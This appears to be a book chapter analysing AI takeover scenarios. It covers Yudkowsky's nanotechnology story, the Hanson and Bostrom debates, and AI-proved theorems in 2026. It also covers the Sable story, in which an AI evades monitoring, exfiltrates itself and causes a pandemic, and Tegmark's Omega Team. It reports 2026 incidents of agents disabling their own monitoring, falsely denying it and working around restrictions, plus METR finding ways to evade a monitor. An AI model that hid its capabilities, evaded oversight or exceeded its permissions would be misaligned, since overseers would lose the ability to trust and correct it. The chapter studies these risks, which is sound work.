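Yudkowsky's week ends with molecular nanotechnology, which by 2006 had been the standard choice for years. Drexler had described it to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), so a writer could cite published engineering calculations instead of inventing a technology. Nanotechnology also suits a fast mind, since Drexler calculated that machines with parts a million times smaller would work a million times as fast and produce a million times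 as much for their weight. Atoms are precise parts that nobody has to manufacture. If the machines could copy themselves once an hour, a single one would become more than 10²⁴ in eighty hours, provided they didn't run out of resources.

Many chemists doubted that such machines could exist. Richard Smalley, who had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that a device that put every atom in its place would need "magic fingers", in a passage quoted by Drexler's Foresight Institute. Real fingers, he argued, would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated the question.

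Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that a machine that works in water cannot make steel, copper, silicon crystals or most of the other materials modern technology relies on. A machine that did similar chemistry without water, he wrote, would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

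In his second letter, Drexler described a system more like a factory than a cell, with conveyors, positioning arms and computer control. He argued that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably this way.

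The "fingers" objection seems to miss what Drexler proposed, but the short list is a serious problem. When a reaction gives the wrong product, Drexler would change the conditions or choose a different target. That is sensible engineering, but it amounts to trial and error unless the designer can reliably calculate the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky had a related complaint about *Nanosystems*. He thought Drexler's assumptions were properly conservative except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component fails at once, visibly and without side effects.

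The two men's letters did not settle whether the machines are possible. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version, which is weaker than a case for it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, later found too little consensus on feasibility to know how useful policy research would be. It also found little explicit attention to the idea in universities.

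### Testing the chain

The first step in Yudkowsky's scenario has largely come true. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. In 2024, two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins with computers. AlphaFold's success depended on experiments, not just reasoning, because its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over roughly half a century.

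Six years later, nobody has built Drexler's machines. This shows that the folding problem wasn't the main obstacle, because human laboratories would have had time to make some progress on the remaining steps if those steps were routine. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose story is about a fast general mind, which AlphaFold is not.

The first step also requires more than predicting a protein's shape. The mind in the story has to design molecules that work together as a machine, and a protein can have exactly the intended shape and still not work. The next two steps were always the easiest to believe, because commercial laboratories already made molecules to order in 2008 and the person who receives the parcel can follow instructions without understanding the plan.

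The last two links are the most doubtful. The molecules have to form a machine that builds things on command, and that machine has to lead to Drexler's kind, which works without water. There is some support for the first of these in nature, since ribosomes follow instructions to make proteins, and cells copy themselves. There is no natural example of the second, and Smalley's objection applies here. The path Drexler proposed in 2003 has much the same stages as Yudkowsky's, starting with molecular machines in liquid and using each generation to gain more control over the next. But Drexler expected a coordinated engineering programme and did not suggest that anyone could finish it in a week.

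The time needed depends on how many times the mind has to test something before it has fast tools. If each round of ordering and testing takes three days, fifty rounds take five months, however fast the mind thinks. At a million-fold speed-up, it would have about 8,200 subjective years to consider each result before the next arrived. That would surely reduce the number of rounds, but nobody can say whether to forty or to two. Even five months would be extraordinarily fast. A reader who doubts that a week is enough could still expect a fast mind to develop the technology soon, if Drexler's machines are possible at all.

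### Hanson on factories and local take-off

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was more interested in the industry that such machines would have to replace. He and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson doubted that a small box could make anything cheaply, because large plants often produce at lower cost. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with the volume of its equipment, while its cost grows with the surface area. A plant with eight times the output therefore costs only four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Transport costs and demand for variety favour smaller, local plants, so production may become more local or less, and Hanson saw no general law favouring the small box. He added that manufacturers often don't know how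 they achieve the quality they do.

His *Social Scenarios* describes five versions of nanotechnology, from conservative to radical, each adding further assumptions about production. In the mildest, people can put some atoms where they want them, which may give them cheaper computers and sensors. Someone could accept this version and still reject the small box.

In the comments, Hanson observed that local manufacturing mattered to an AI that wanted to build equipment undetected, and Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could invent cover stories for whatever it ordered. Hanson doubted that "a few mail-order proteins" would be enough for an AI to seize control of the planet. Yudkowsky asked why not, given that ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories. Hanson answered that he was only pointing out how much intelligence the story assumed. In the story, a week-old AI that had done nothing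 visible except place an order would have to know how to build a tiny industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

Yudkowsky had conceded something similar about nanotechnology developed by humans. A machine might make 25 percent of its own parts, or 90 percent, and still need an expensive chip from outside. Countries racing to build self-copying machines might therefore pass through these stages at nearly the same time, with none gaining a sudden military advantage. He could believe in such a gradual path mainly because he expected design and debugging to remain difficult after manufacturing had become easy. Some bugs appear only when a machine runs, so the mind in the chapter may not escape this difficulty entirely, even with thousands of years to think about the design.

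The two also disagreed about local take-off, in which one AI project pulls far ahead of everyone else mostly by its own efforts. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. He offered Douglas Engelbart as a warning. Engelbart's team tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse and networked hypertext, but it never became radically more productive than other people, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

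Hanson thought AI would be similar. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few most basic design choices, from its content, the many smaller pieces of knowledge it contains. If progress comes mainly from content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry may grow very fast without one project leaving the others behind. A single project could pull that far ahead if it found a long run of architectural insights. But even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a million times, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. He also saw little sign of such insights in the history of AI.

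Yudkowsky replied that Hanson treated AIs as cheap workers and never considered the effects of making a single mind bigger, faster or better designed. Four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. A 2 GHz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week, which seems a short time to people. An AI might also suddenly gain much more computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly secured machines on the internet.

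On the evidence so far, Hanson was closer about how AI would develop. Today's leading models owe much of their ability to vast amounts of human writing, which is content in his sense, and they run in data centres that depend on a worldwide supply chain. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that an ordinary desktop computer could support a mind about as capable as a human one. Rival companies have also stayed close in capability. In November 2026, two of them released proofs of the same famous theorem on the same day. However, people still largely build today's AI, and the dispute was about what happens when AI does the building. Close competition also does not answer Yudkowsky's point that AIs could collectively outpace humans even if none of them outpaced the others.

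### Mathematics, where thought is enough

A mathematician can get from known axioms to a proof without experiments, so a fast mind working on a theorem like that one needs neither Drexler's machines nor Hanson's factories. In 2026, AI settled a series of famous open problems this way.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed by other polynomials. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture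 counterexample* (2026), noted that people can verify it extremely quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force.

Computers checked several later results. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a proof so that a machine verifies every step. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof had a Lean version by the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October, alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. This algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

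A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) that OpenAI had published the faster method in October and outside researchers had since re-proved it themselves. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean.

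The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only Lean code. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

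The two main organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof a day later. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), reports that they applied four tests, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement:

- The code had to prove the right statement. Alpöge had used the library's existing definition of the hypothesis, which specialists had examined many times.
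- The whole library had to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, on machines with about 100 gigabytes of memory to spare.
- Nobody could have slipped in a changed definition or an extra axiom. Volunteers wrote the hypothesis out again in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched.
- A bug in Lean itself could not be responsible. Several separately written checkers went through the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes, and one of them took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

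These results support part of what Yudkowsky argued in 2008. In principle, the answer to the Riemann hypothesis followed from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, but for generations nobody could derive it. People evidently miss a great deal of what follows from what they already know, and AI can now find some of it without new observations. Mathematics also suits a fast mind because the checkers need only minutes to verify even a proof of this size, so the mind can fail and try again with little waiting.

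Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. A program can reject a wrong prediction about an untested molecule only if its model of chemistry is accurate in that case, and someone has to measure real molecules to find out whether it is. Lean could not perform the first of Buzzard's tests, which asks whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For that, mathematicians could rely on a definition they had examined for years. In laboratory science, the corresponding question is whether the model fits the world, and answering it is much of the work. In medicine, answering it can take years for each treatment.

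Yudkowsky could answer that chemistry is closer to mathematics than this suggests. Physicists have known the equations for electrons in molecules since the 1920s, so the behaviour of Drexler's machines should follow from them as a theorem follows from axioms. In general, though, the computation needed to solve those equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, at least on ordinary computers. Chemists therefore use approximations and compare them with experiments to learn where they fail. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also find much better approximations, and then it would need fewer experiments. The theorems of 2026 make that easier to believe, but we can't infer from them how many experiments would remain, and a week is long enough for only about two.

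## Bostrom and the Sable story: six abilities that add up to taking control

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom retells Yudkowsky's one-week story and points out that only designing the first molecules and getting from the crude machine to advanced nanotechnology need superhuman ability. The plan itself does not, since a human came up with it. Bostrom treats the story as one example of a more general possibility. He supposes that a superintelligent program exists, wants to take control of the world and has no equal among machines, and he asks whether it could succeed.

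### The six superpowers

Bostrom remarks that even if we could show that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be good at little except IQ tests. He therefore lists six tasks that would matter to an agent seeking power, and says a system that does one of them well enough has the matching "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills it requires | What an AI could use it for |
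|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Designing AI and improving how minds work | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Gaining human helpers, influencing governments, talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Taking computing power, money or control of machines |
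| Technology research | Designing new technologies and the steps that lead to them | Weapons, surveillance, space travel |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that people pay for | Buying influence, services and hardware |

*Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's guide to the chapter, counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. To have the research superpower, a machine would have to outdo all the world's laboratories put together, so only one agent at a time can have a particular superpower. Five equally capable AIs might each do better research than the whole human race, but none would have the research superpower, because the rest of civilization would include the other four. A critic who expects rival AIs to remain similar in ability can therefore reject the scenario without doubting that they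 will be extremely capable.

Bostrom thinks one superpower may be enough to obtain the rest. An early AI might fit the popular image of a nerdy machine, good at mathematics and hopeless with people, but if it were good enough at designing minds, it could give itself social skills. An AI that was best at strategy could arrange for human programmers to spend their time improving it.

Money is a less certain route. One member of the reading group worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it came to own much of the world. Another replied that people would shut the stock markets for good before letting that happen. An AI that relies on human institutions is vulnerable because people can change the rules when they see it winning.

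Bostrom is less sure whether a system could have one superpower for long without gaining the others. A huge group of human-like minds might create great wealth and still plan badly. An AI might design any molecular machine its users asked for and be helpless at everything else. But he suspects that even this specialist would need broad abilities, because it would have to work out what its users meant, deal with unexpected faults and get materials.

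### From a lead to control of the world

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The United States may have come close to having one between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, but it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back with such a lead, and argues that these reasons would restrain a machine less. A nuclear war of conquest would have been almost unthinkably destructive, but a power with a much larger technological lead might be able to disarm everyone else without hurting anybody.

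Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can push out the other twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five can push out the remaining fifteen. Anyone who expects this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI would have no fellow conspirators to fear, as long as all its copies kept the same goals.

Bostrom's takeover has four phases:

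1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, although people still do most of the work.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes better at designing AI than its makers are, and an intelligence explosion follows. It gains the amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five.
3. Covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. It collects money, computing power and human helpers.
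4. Overt implementation. The AI no longer needs secrecy and pursues its goals openly. It may begin by eliminating everyone who could oppose it. If it is certain that nobody can interfere, it may simply start to build, and people die because its construction destroys their habitat.

Bostrom asks readers not to fix on the details, which are illustrations. A superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so a concrete scenario shows only the least it could do. He also assumes that the AI won't adopt a plan that present-day people can see would fail. That is a fair assumption about a very intelligent agent, but it makes the argument hard to test. The AI would supposedly have avoided any flaw a critic finds in a particular plan, so the critic has to find an obstacle that every plan would face.

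Some critics look for one in the second phase. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the AI's effort grows in step with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, this is the equation for self-improvement with k = 1. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, admires the book but reports a doubt raised by the researcher Katja Grace. She found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve much faster when people spend more on them. If so, the moment when the AI takes over its own development might matter less than Bostrom thinks. Money is a crude measure of effort, though, and it cannot buy researchers of a kind that doesn't exist yet.

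An AI that completed the fourth phase would have vast resources. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed could reach about 2×10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. A computer that used all the light of one star might perform 10⁴⁷ operations a second. If each star shone for about 10¹⁸ seconds, together they could power at least 10⁸⁵ operations. Emulating a hundred-year human life might take 10²⁷ operations, so this would be enough for about 10⁵⁸ lives.

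Bostrom doesn't think this would require superintelligence. A united and patient humanity with today's abilities could probably do it by going slowly and developing the safest technologies first. In his view, an AI needs its superpowers mainly to overcome its opponents, and once it has none, much more modest abilities would be enough.

### The elephant and the mouse

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence would bring such power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular control over nature. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to us as we relate to a mouse. Davis asks, "But what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger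 brains than mice but do not control their lives.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made a similar point in an interview that Brundage quotes. He suggested that AI research might one day stall because problems become exponentially more complex, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent. Computers would then be about as smart as people, but with quicker access to much more knowledge.

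Davis adds that running faster only saves time. If machine B is ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do everything B can if its users will wait ten times as long. He also complains that Bostrom credits superintelligence with "virtual omnipotence", including the ability to outwit eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved or exterminated.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent, and that it would not need to be. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is plenty that people cannot do. MIRI also argues that saving time is exactly what makes a fast mind dangerous. It compares a million-fold speed-up to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and suggests that this person could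 conceivably come to dominate the age.

MIRI is right about omnipotence and mostly right about time. Davis's slower machine can reach the same answer only if it has enough time, and an opponent would not wait. The comparison with a time traveller is less convincing, because he arrives with finished inventions that took whole societies centuries of experiment, while a fast mind would have to make its own. MIRI concedes in a footnote to the reply that a bottleneck such as building a giant particle accelerator could delay such a mind, and adds that people could then monitor it more easily.

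Davis's elephant example is harder to dismiss. MIRI replies that the gap between people and a machine could be far larger than the gap between elephants and mice, but Davis is questioning whether such a gap brings power at all. MIRI's better answer, in the same reply, is that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, and elephants have no great advantage over mice in that sense. MIRI also admits that this definition makes the link between intelligence and power close to trivial. The remaining dispute is over whether AI will have the six abilities, and the size of an elephant's brain is little evidence about that.

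### Whether human power came from culture

Another explanation of human dominance is that it comes mostly from culture. No single person, however bright, could invent metalworking, vaccines and computers from nothing, and people can use all three because earlier generations passed on what they learned. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that our greater intelligence lets us transmit culture more efficiently, so that knowledge builds up. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant asked why we should credit general intelligence rather than some narrower improvement in storing and communicating information. Another observed that our abilities have grown enormously in the last 20,000 years, which changes in human intelligence cannot explain. A third replied that Stone Age people had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never came close to doing.

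If culture explains most of the difference, a lone genius in a computer is less frightening than Bostrom suggests. But machines have an advantage in acquiring culture, because language models learn from a large part of everything people have written, and copies of a program can share what they learn exactly, without years of schooling. They may still lack the part of culture that nobody writes down, such as how a particular factory gets its quality right or why the members of an organisation trust one another. An AI could acquire much of that only by working with people or by taking over what they have built.

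Davis also finds the social manipulation superpower reassuring. He argues that a master manipulator would have to understand what people consider moral, and he sees no great technical difficulty in getting an AI that understands morality to behave morally. MIRI replies that understanding alone gives little protection, because one can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, as successful swindlers often do.

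### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell a longer takeover story in three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). SuperSummary's study guide of the same name outlines these chapters in detail. In the story, a company called Galvanic has just finished training an AI named Sable, which has a long-term memory like a person's, performs better the more computers it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written to accompany a video version of the story, notes that the most powerful models at the time lacked several of these capabilities.

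Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 processors to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. During the night, Sable's thinking changes so much that the company's monitoring can no longer track it, and Sable concludes that it could achieve more without the company's restrictions. It proves a few modest theorems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone to avoid attention. It also influences the versions of itself that Galvanic will sell.

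Customers install those versions, which begin to cooperate. Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company's control and collects money, computing power and human helpers, many of whom don't know what they are helping. It also holds back rival AI projects. Later it causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. People depend on it for treatments, give it more and more computing power, and let robots replace workers who have died.

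Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself until the third year. It then quickly becomes a superintelligence, develops nanotechnology in about a week, and turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and space probes. People die because Sable kills them or uses up what they need to live.

The Sable story includes all four of Bostrom's phases, but in a different order. The training and the test night belong to pre-criticality. Covert preparation takes up most of the story, and explosive self-improvement comes after it, just before Sable acts in the open. Sable delays improving itself because it cannot be sure that a smarter version would still want what it wants, which is the same problem people have with Sable. In 1962, Good attributed a similar reluctance to a selfish machine.

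The Sable story depends less on an intelligence explosion than Bostrom's does, because Sable has beaten humanity before the explosion starts. Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth therefore hardly affect the main part of the plot. Sable may not even have a superpower in Bostrom's sense by then, since some military AI laboratories remain beyond its reach. It wins by combining abilities. Stolen or earned money pays for computers and helpers, the helpers reach places that software cannot, and a specialist version of Sable does the biological research. This is more realistic, but it requires a long series of steps during which nobody discovers what is going on.

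In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could have let Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and gone straight from the opening to the nanotechnology. They thought that version was plausible too, but readers would have found it harder to believe.

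### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow their plot and offer only the ending as a prediction. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thinks their book makes a solid case and particularly likes its distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Predicting the winning lottery numbers is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket will lose is an easy one. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Although you cannot foresee its moves, "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", as they write in a line quoted by SuperSummary.

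Yudkowsky had already made this point with Deep Blue. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he added that he would predict the same moves for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov was the better player had to be about who would win.

The reasoning is sound for chess because ratings are based on past games. Under the usual rating system, someone rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99 percent. The lottery also has known odds. But nobody has a rating for an AI in a contest with humanity, and Bostrom rejected chess ratings as a guide to what a superintelligence could do.

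Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* identifies further differences between chess and the real world. Both chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. In the real world, much is hidden from everyone, and a rogue AI would start with almost nothing while governments and companies held nearly all the resources. If Stockfish had to start without its queen and most of its other pieces, the result would be harder to predict. The review adds that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining much political power, while less brilliant leaders stayed in charge. These examples are useful, but neither man tried to seize power, and the difference in intelligence between Turing and Churchill was tiny compared with the one in the story.

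Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would have many options, so if one plan failed, it could try another. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and failure has no consequences. After ten attempts, the AI has an 89 percent chance of having succeeded at least once. If each attempt also has a 20 percent chance of failing in a way that exposes the AI, after which people shut it down, its chance of success over ten attempts falls to about 50 percent, and further attempts barely raise it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the AI's chance of success depends on whether its failures expose it.

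80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists an essay titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* among the book's critiques. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. If refuting any one step leaves the conclusion untouched, it is hard to say what would count against it. One reply is that the conclusion could be tested more generally, for example by whether AIs that are much better than people at many tasks remain easy to stop.

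### What reviewers made of the story

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander takes the danger seriously and recommends the book as an introduction, but he criticizes the Sable story. He puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent, while Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of it. He objects in particular to the assumption that a new technique makes Sable much smarter when it runs on many computers at once. Under this assumption, a single AI becomes dangerous overnight, rather than many competing AIs improving over several years. Alexander thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares really expect something like this, it is their main disagreement with more moderate people and they should have argued for it. He also finds the hacking and the plots unnecessary, because he expects companies to hand the economy over to AI without being tricked.

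Companies now run AI agents in large teams, so part of the technique looks less exotic than it did in 2025. A sudden jump that leaves every rival behind is still an assumption. The If Anyone Builds It website says the story has only one AI as smart as Sable partly because this is realistic, but the leading companies have stayed close together since the book came out.

Understanding AI gives more weight to rival AIs. A person who is losing to a chess program can start another copy of it and play the moves it suggests, which gives about an even chance. People threatened by a rogue AI could likewise ask other AIs for help, and the best AI would then have to defeat humans advised by the second-best. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that people would not know how to keep any of these AIs on their side, and that the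 AIs might cooperate with one another instead. This reply is much weaker if companies can make their AIs even fairly reliable, because an AI that wanted to conspire would risk having the others report it.

The reviewer in Understanding AI also finds a tension in the book. Its early chapters argue that engineers grow AIs rather than craft them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict in detail what such a process will produce. The authors use evolution as an example, yet they expect a superintelligence to master the design of living things in about a week. Both claims can be true if prediction is hard only because of human limits, but the authors need to show that this is the case. If some of the difficulty comes from the systems themselves, even a superintelligence would have to experiment and wait.

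Kraus rejects certainty in either direction. He thinks the obstacles Sable overcomes are a list of things people could improve, such as the security of AI companies and laboratories, and the monitoring of AI systems by other AI systems. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* accepts that such measures could make the world a little more secure. Kraus also complains that the rest of the world in the story stands still. Sable is good enough at mathematics to settle the Riemann hypothesis, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI during years of cyberattacks and disease.

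### What happened in 2026

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the milestone in Sable's first test. The world was more alert by then than the one in the story. Outside evaluators were examining the leading companies' safety measures, and governments and newspapers were already discussing AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The break-in at another AI company went undiscovered for several days, according to Der Spiegel (2026). In June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called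 the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

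Anthropic made similar disclosures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

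These incidents involved some of the covert preparation Bostrom described, including break-ins, weakened monitoring and a false denial. No one has shown that a long-term plan connected them, and no agent is known to have gained lasting control of anything important. In most of the cases that the companies have explained, the agent seems to have been pursuing its assigned task too hard. Still, some incidents took months to come to light, which is evidence against the idea that people would notice at once. Kraus was right that the world would react, but so far it has reacted to agents that were not trying very hard to hide.

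By Bostrom's standard, no AI had a superpower in December 2026, because several companies had models of similar ability. This was so even though AI was already more persuasive than expert humans in some experiments.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far companies could rely on their defences. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), it reports that two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it and learned that, when they began, it had not covered an important kind of training. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to that training for its most capable models.

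METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what people want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, more than Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

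Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that judgement because their argument concerns machines far more capable than these. Davis and Kraus could accept it too, since they expect people to have time to improve their defences. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as models improve, unless safeguards and training improve enough to compensate.

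## Tegmark's Omega Team: money, media and political power

Sable and the AI in Bostrom's takeover both escape the people who built them. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which the builders stay in charge of their AI and use it to take over the world. Nautilus also published the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017).

The Omega Team, a small group inside a large company, builds an AI called Prometheus. Their colleagues regard them as likeable dreamers. The team believes that someone less idealistic will build such an AI if they don't do it first, and they expect governments to steal Prometheus if the project doesn't stay secret.

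### A weekend and three months

The Omegas have read I. J. Good, so they have designed Prometheus to excel at one task, programming AI systems. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. It is still slightly worse at the task than they are, but much faster, doing thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish a drink. It completes its first redesign by 10 a.m. and reaches version 5.0, which far exceeds their benchmarks, by 2 p.m. Version 10.0 starts earning money that night.

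New versions therefore arrive a little more than an hour apart all day. The Omegas have the impression that progress is accelerating. If they are right, each redesign must improve the AI more than the one before, because the redesigns aren't coming any faster. Tegmark simply assumes this, though Thorstad disputes assumptions of this kind.

The Omegas first earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where businesses pay people small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task on offer. It writes a small program for each kind, and the Omegas run these programs on rented Amazon computers under thousands of invented names. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the Omegas can double their money three times a day. They limit their earnings to about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention.

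By Sunday, Prometheus has watched a few hundred films, taking about a minute for each. That evening the team watches its first film, a cartoon that took most of the day's $1 million in computing to make. The following Friday the team opens an entertainment website, where the first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and passes $100 million a day after three. The team credits the cartoons to small studios in places like Yakutsk, which few journalists will visit.

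### How long money can keep doubling

Money that doubles every eight hours grows by 2^(1/8) − 1, or about 9 percent, an hour, as Tegmark says. A starting sum M₀ becomes

M₀ × 2^(t/8)

after t hours. Tegmark doesn't give the starting sum, but about $18,000 would be enough. If the programs began work at eight on Friday evening, the Omegas would have about $144,000 a day later and would earn $1 million in the next 24 hours, in time to pay for Sunday's film.

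At the same rate, the $18,000 would exceed the yearly output of the world economy, then about $80 trillion, within eleven days. In the story, the size of the market stops the growth in the first few days. Even this limit looks high. Tegmark mentions tens of thousands of people working on Mechanical Turk. If there were 50,000 and they earned $20 a day each, their combined pay would be $1 million a day, and in the story the Omegas take that much without anyone noticing.

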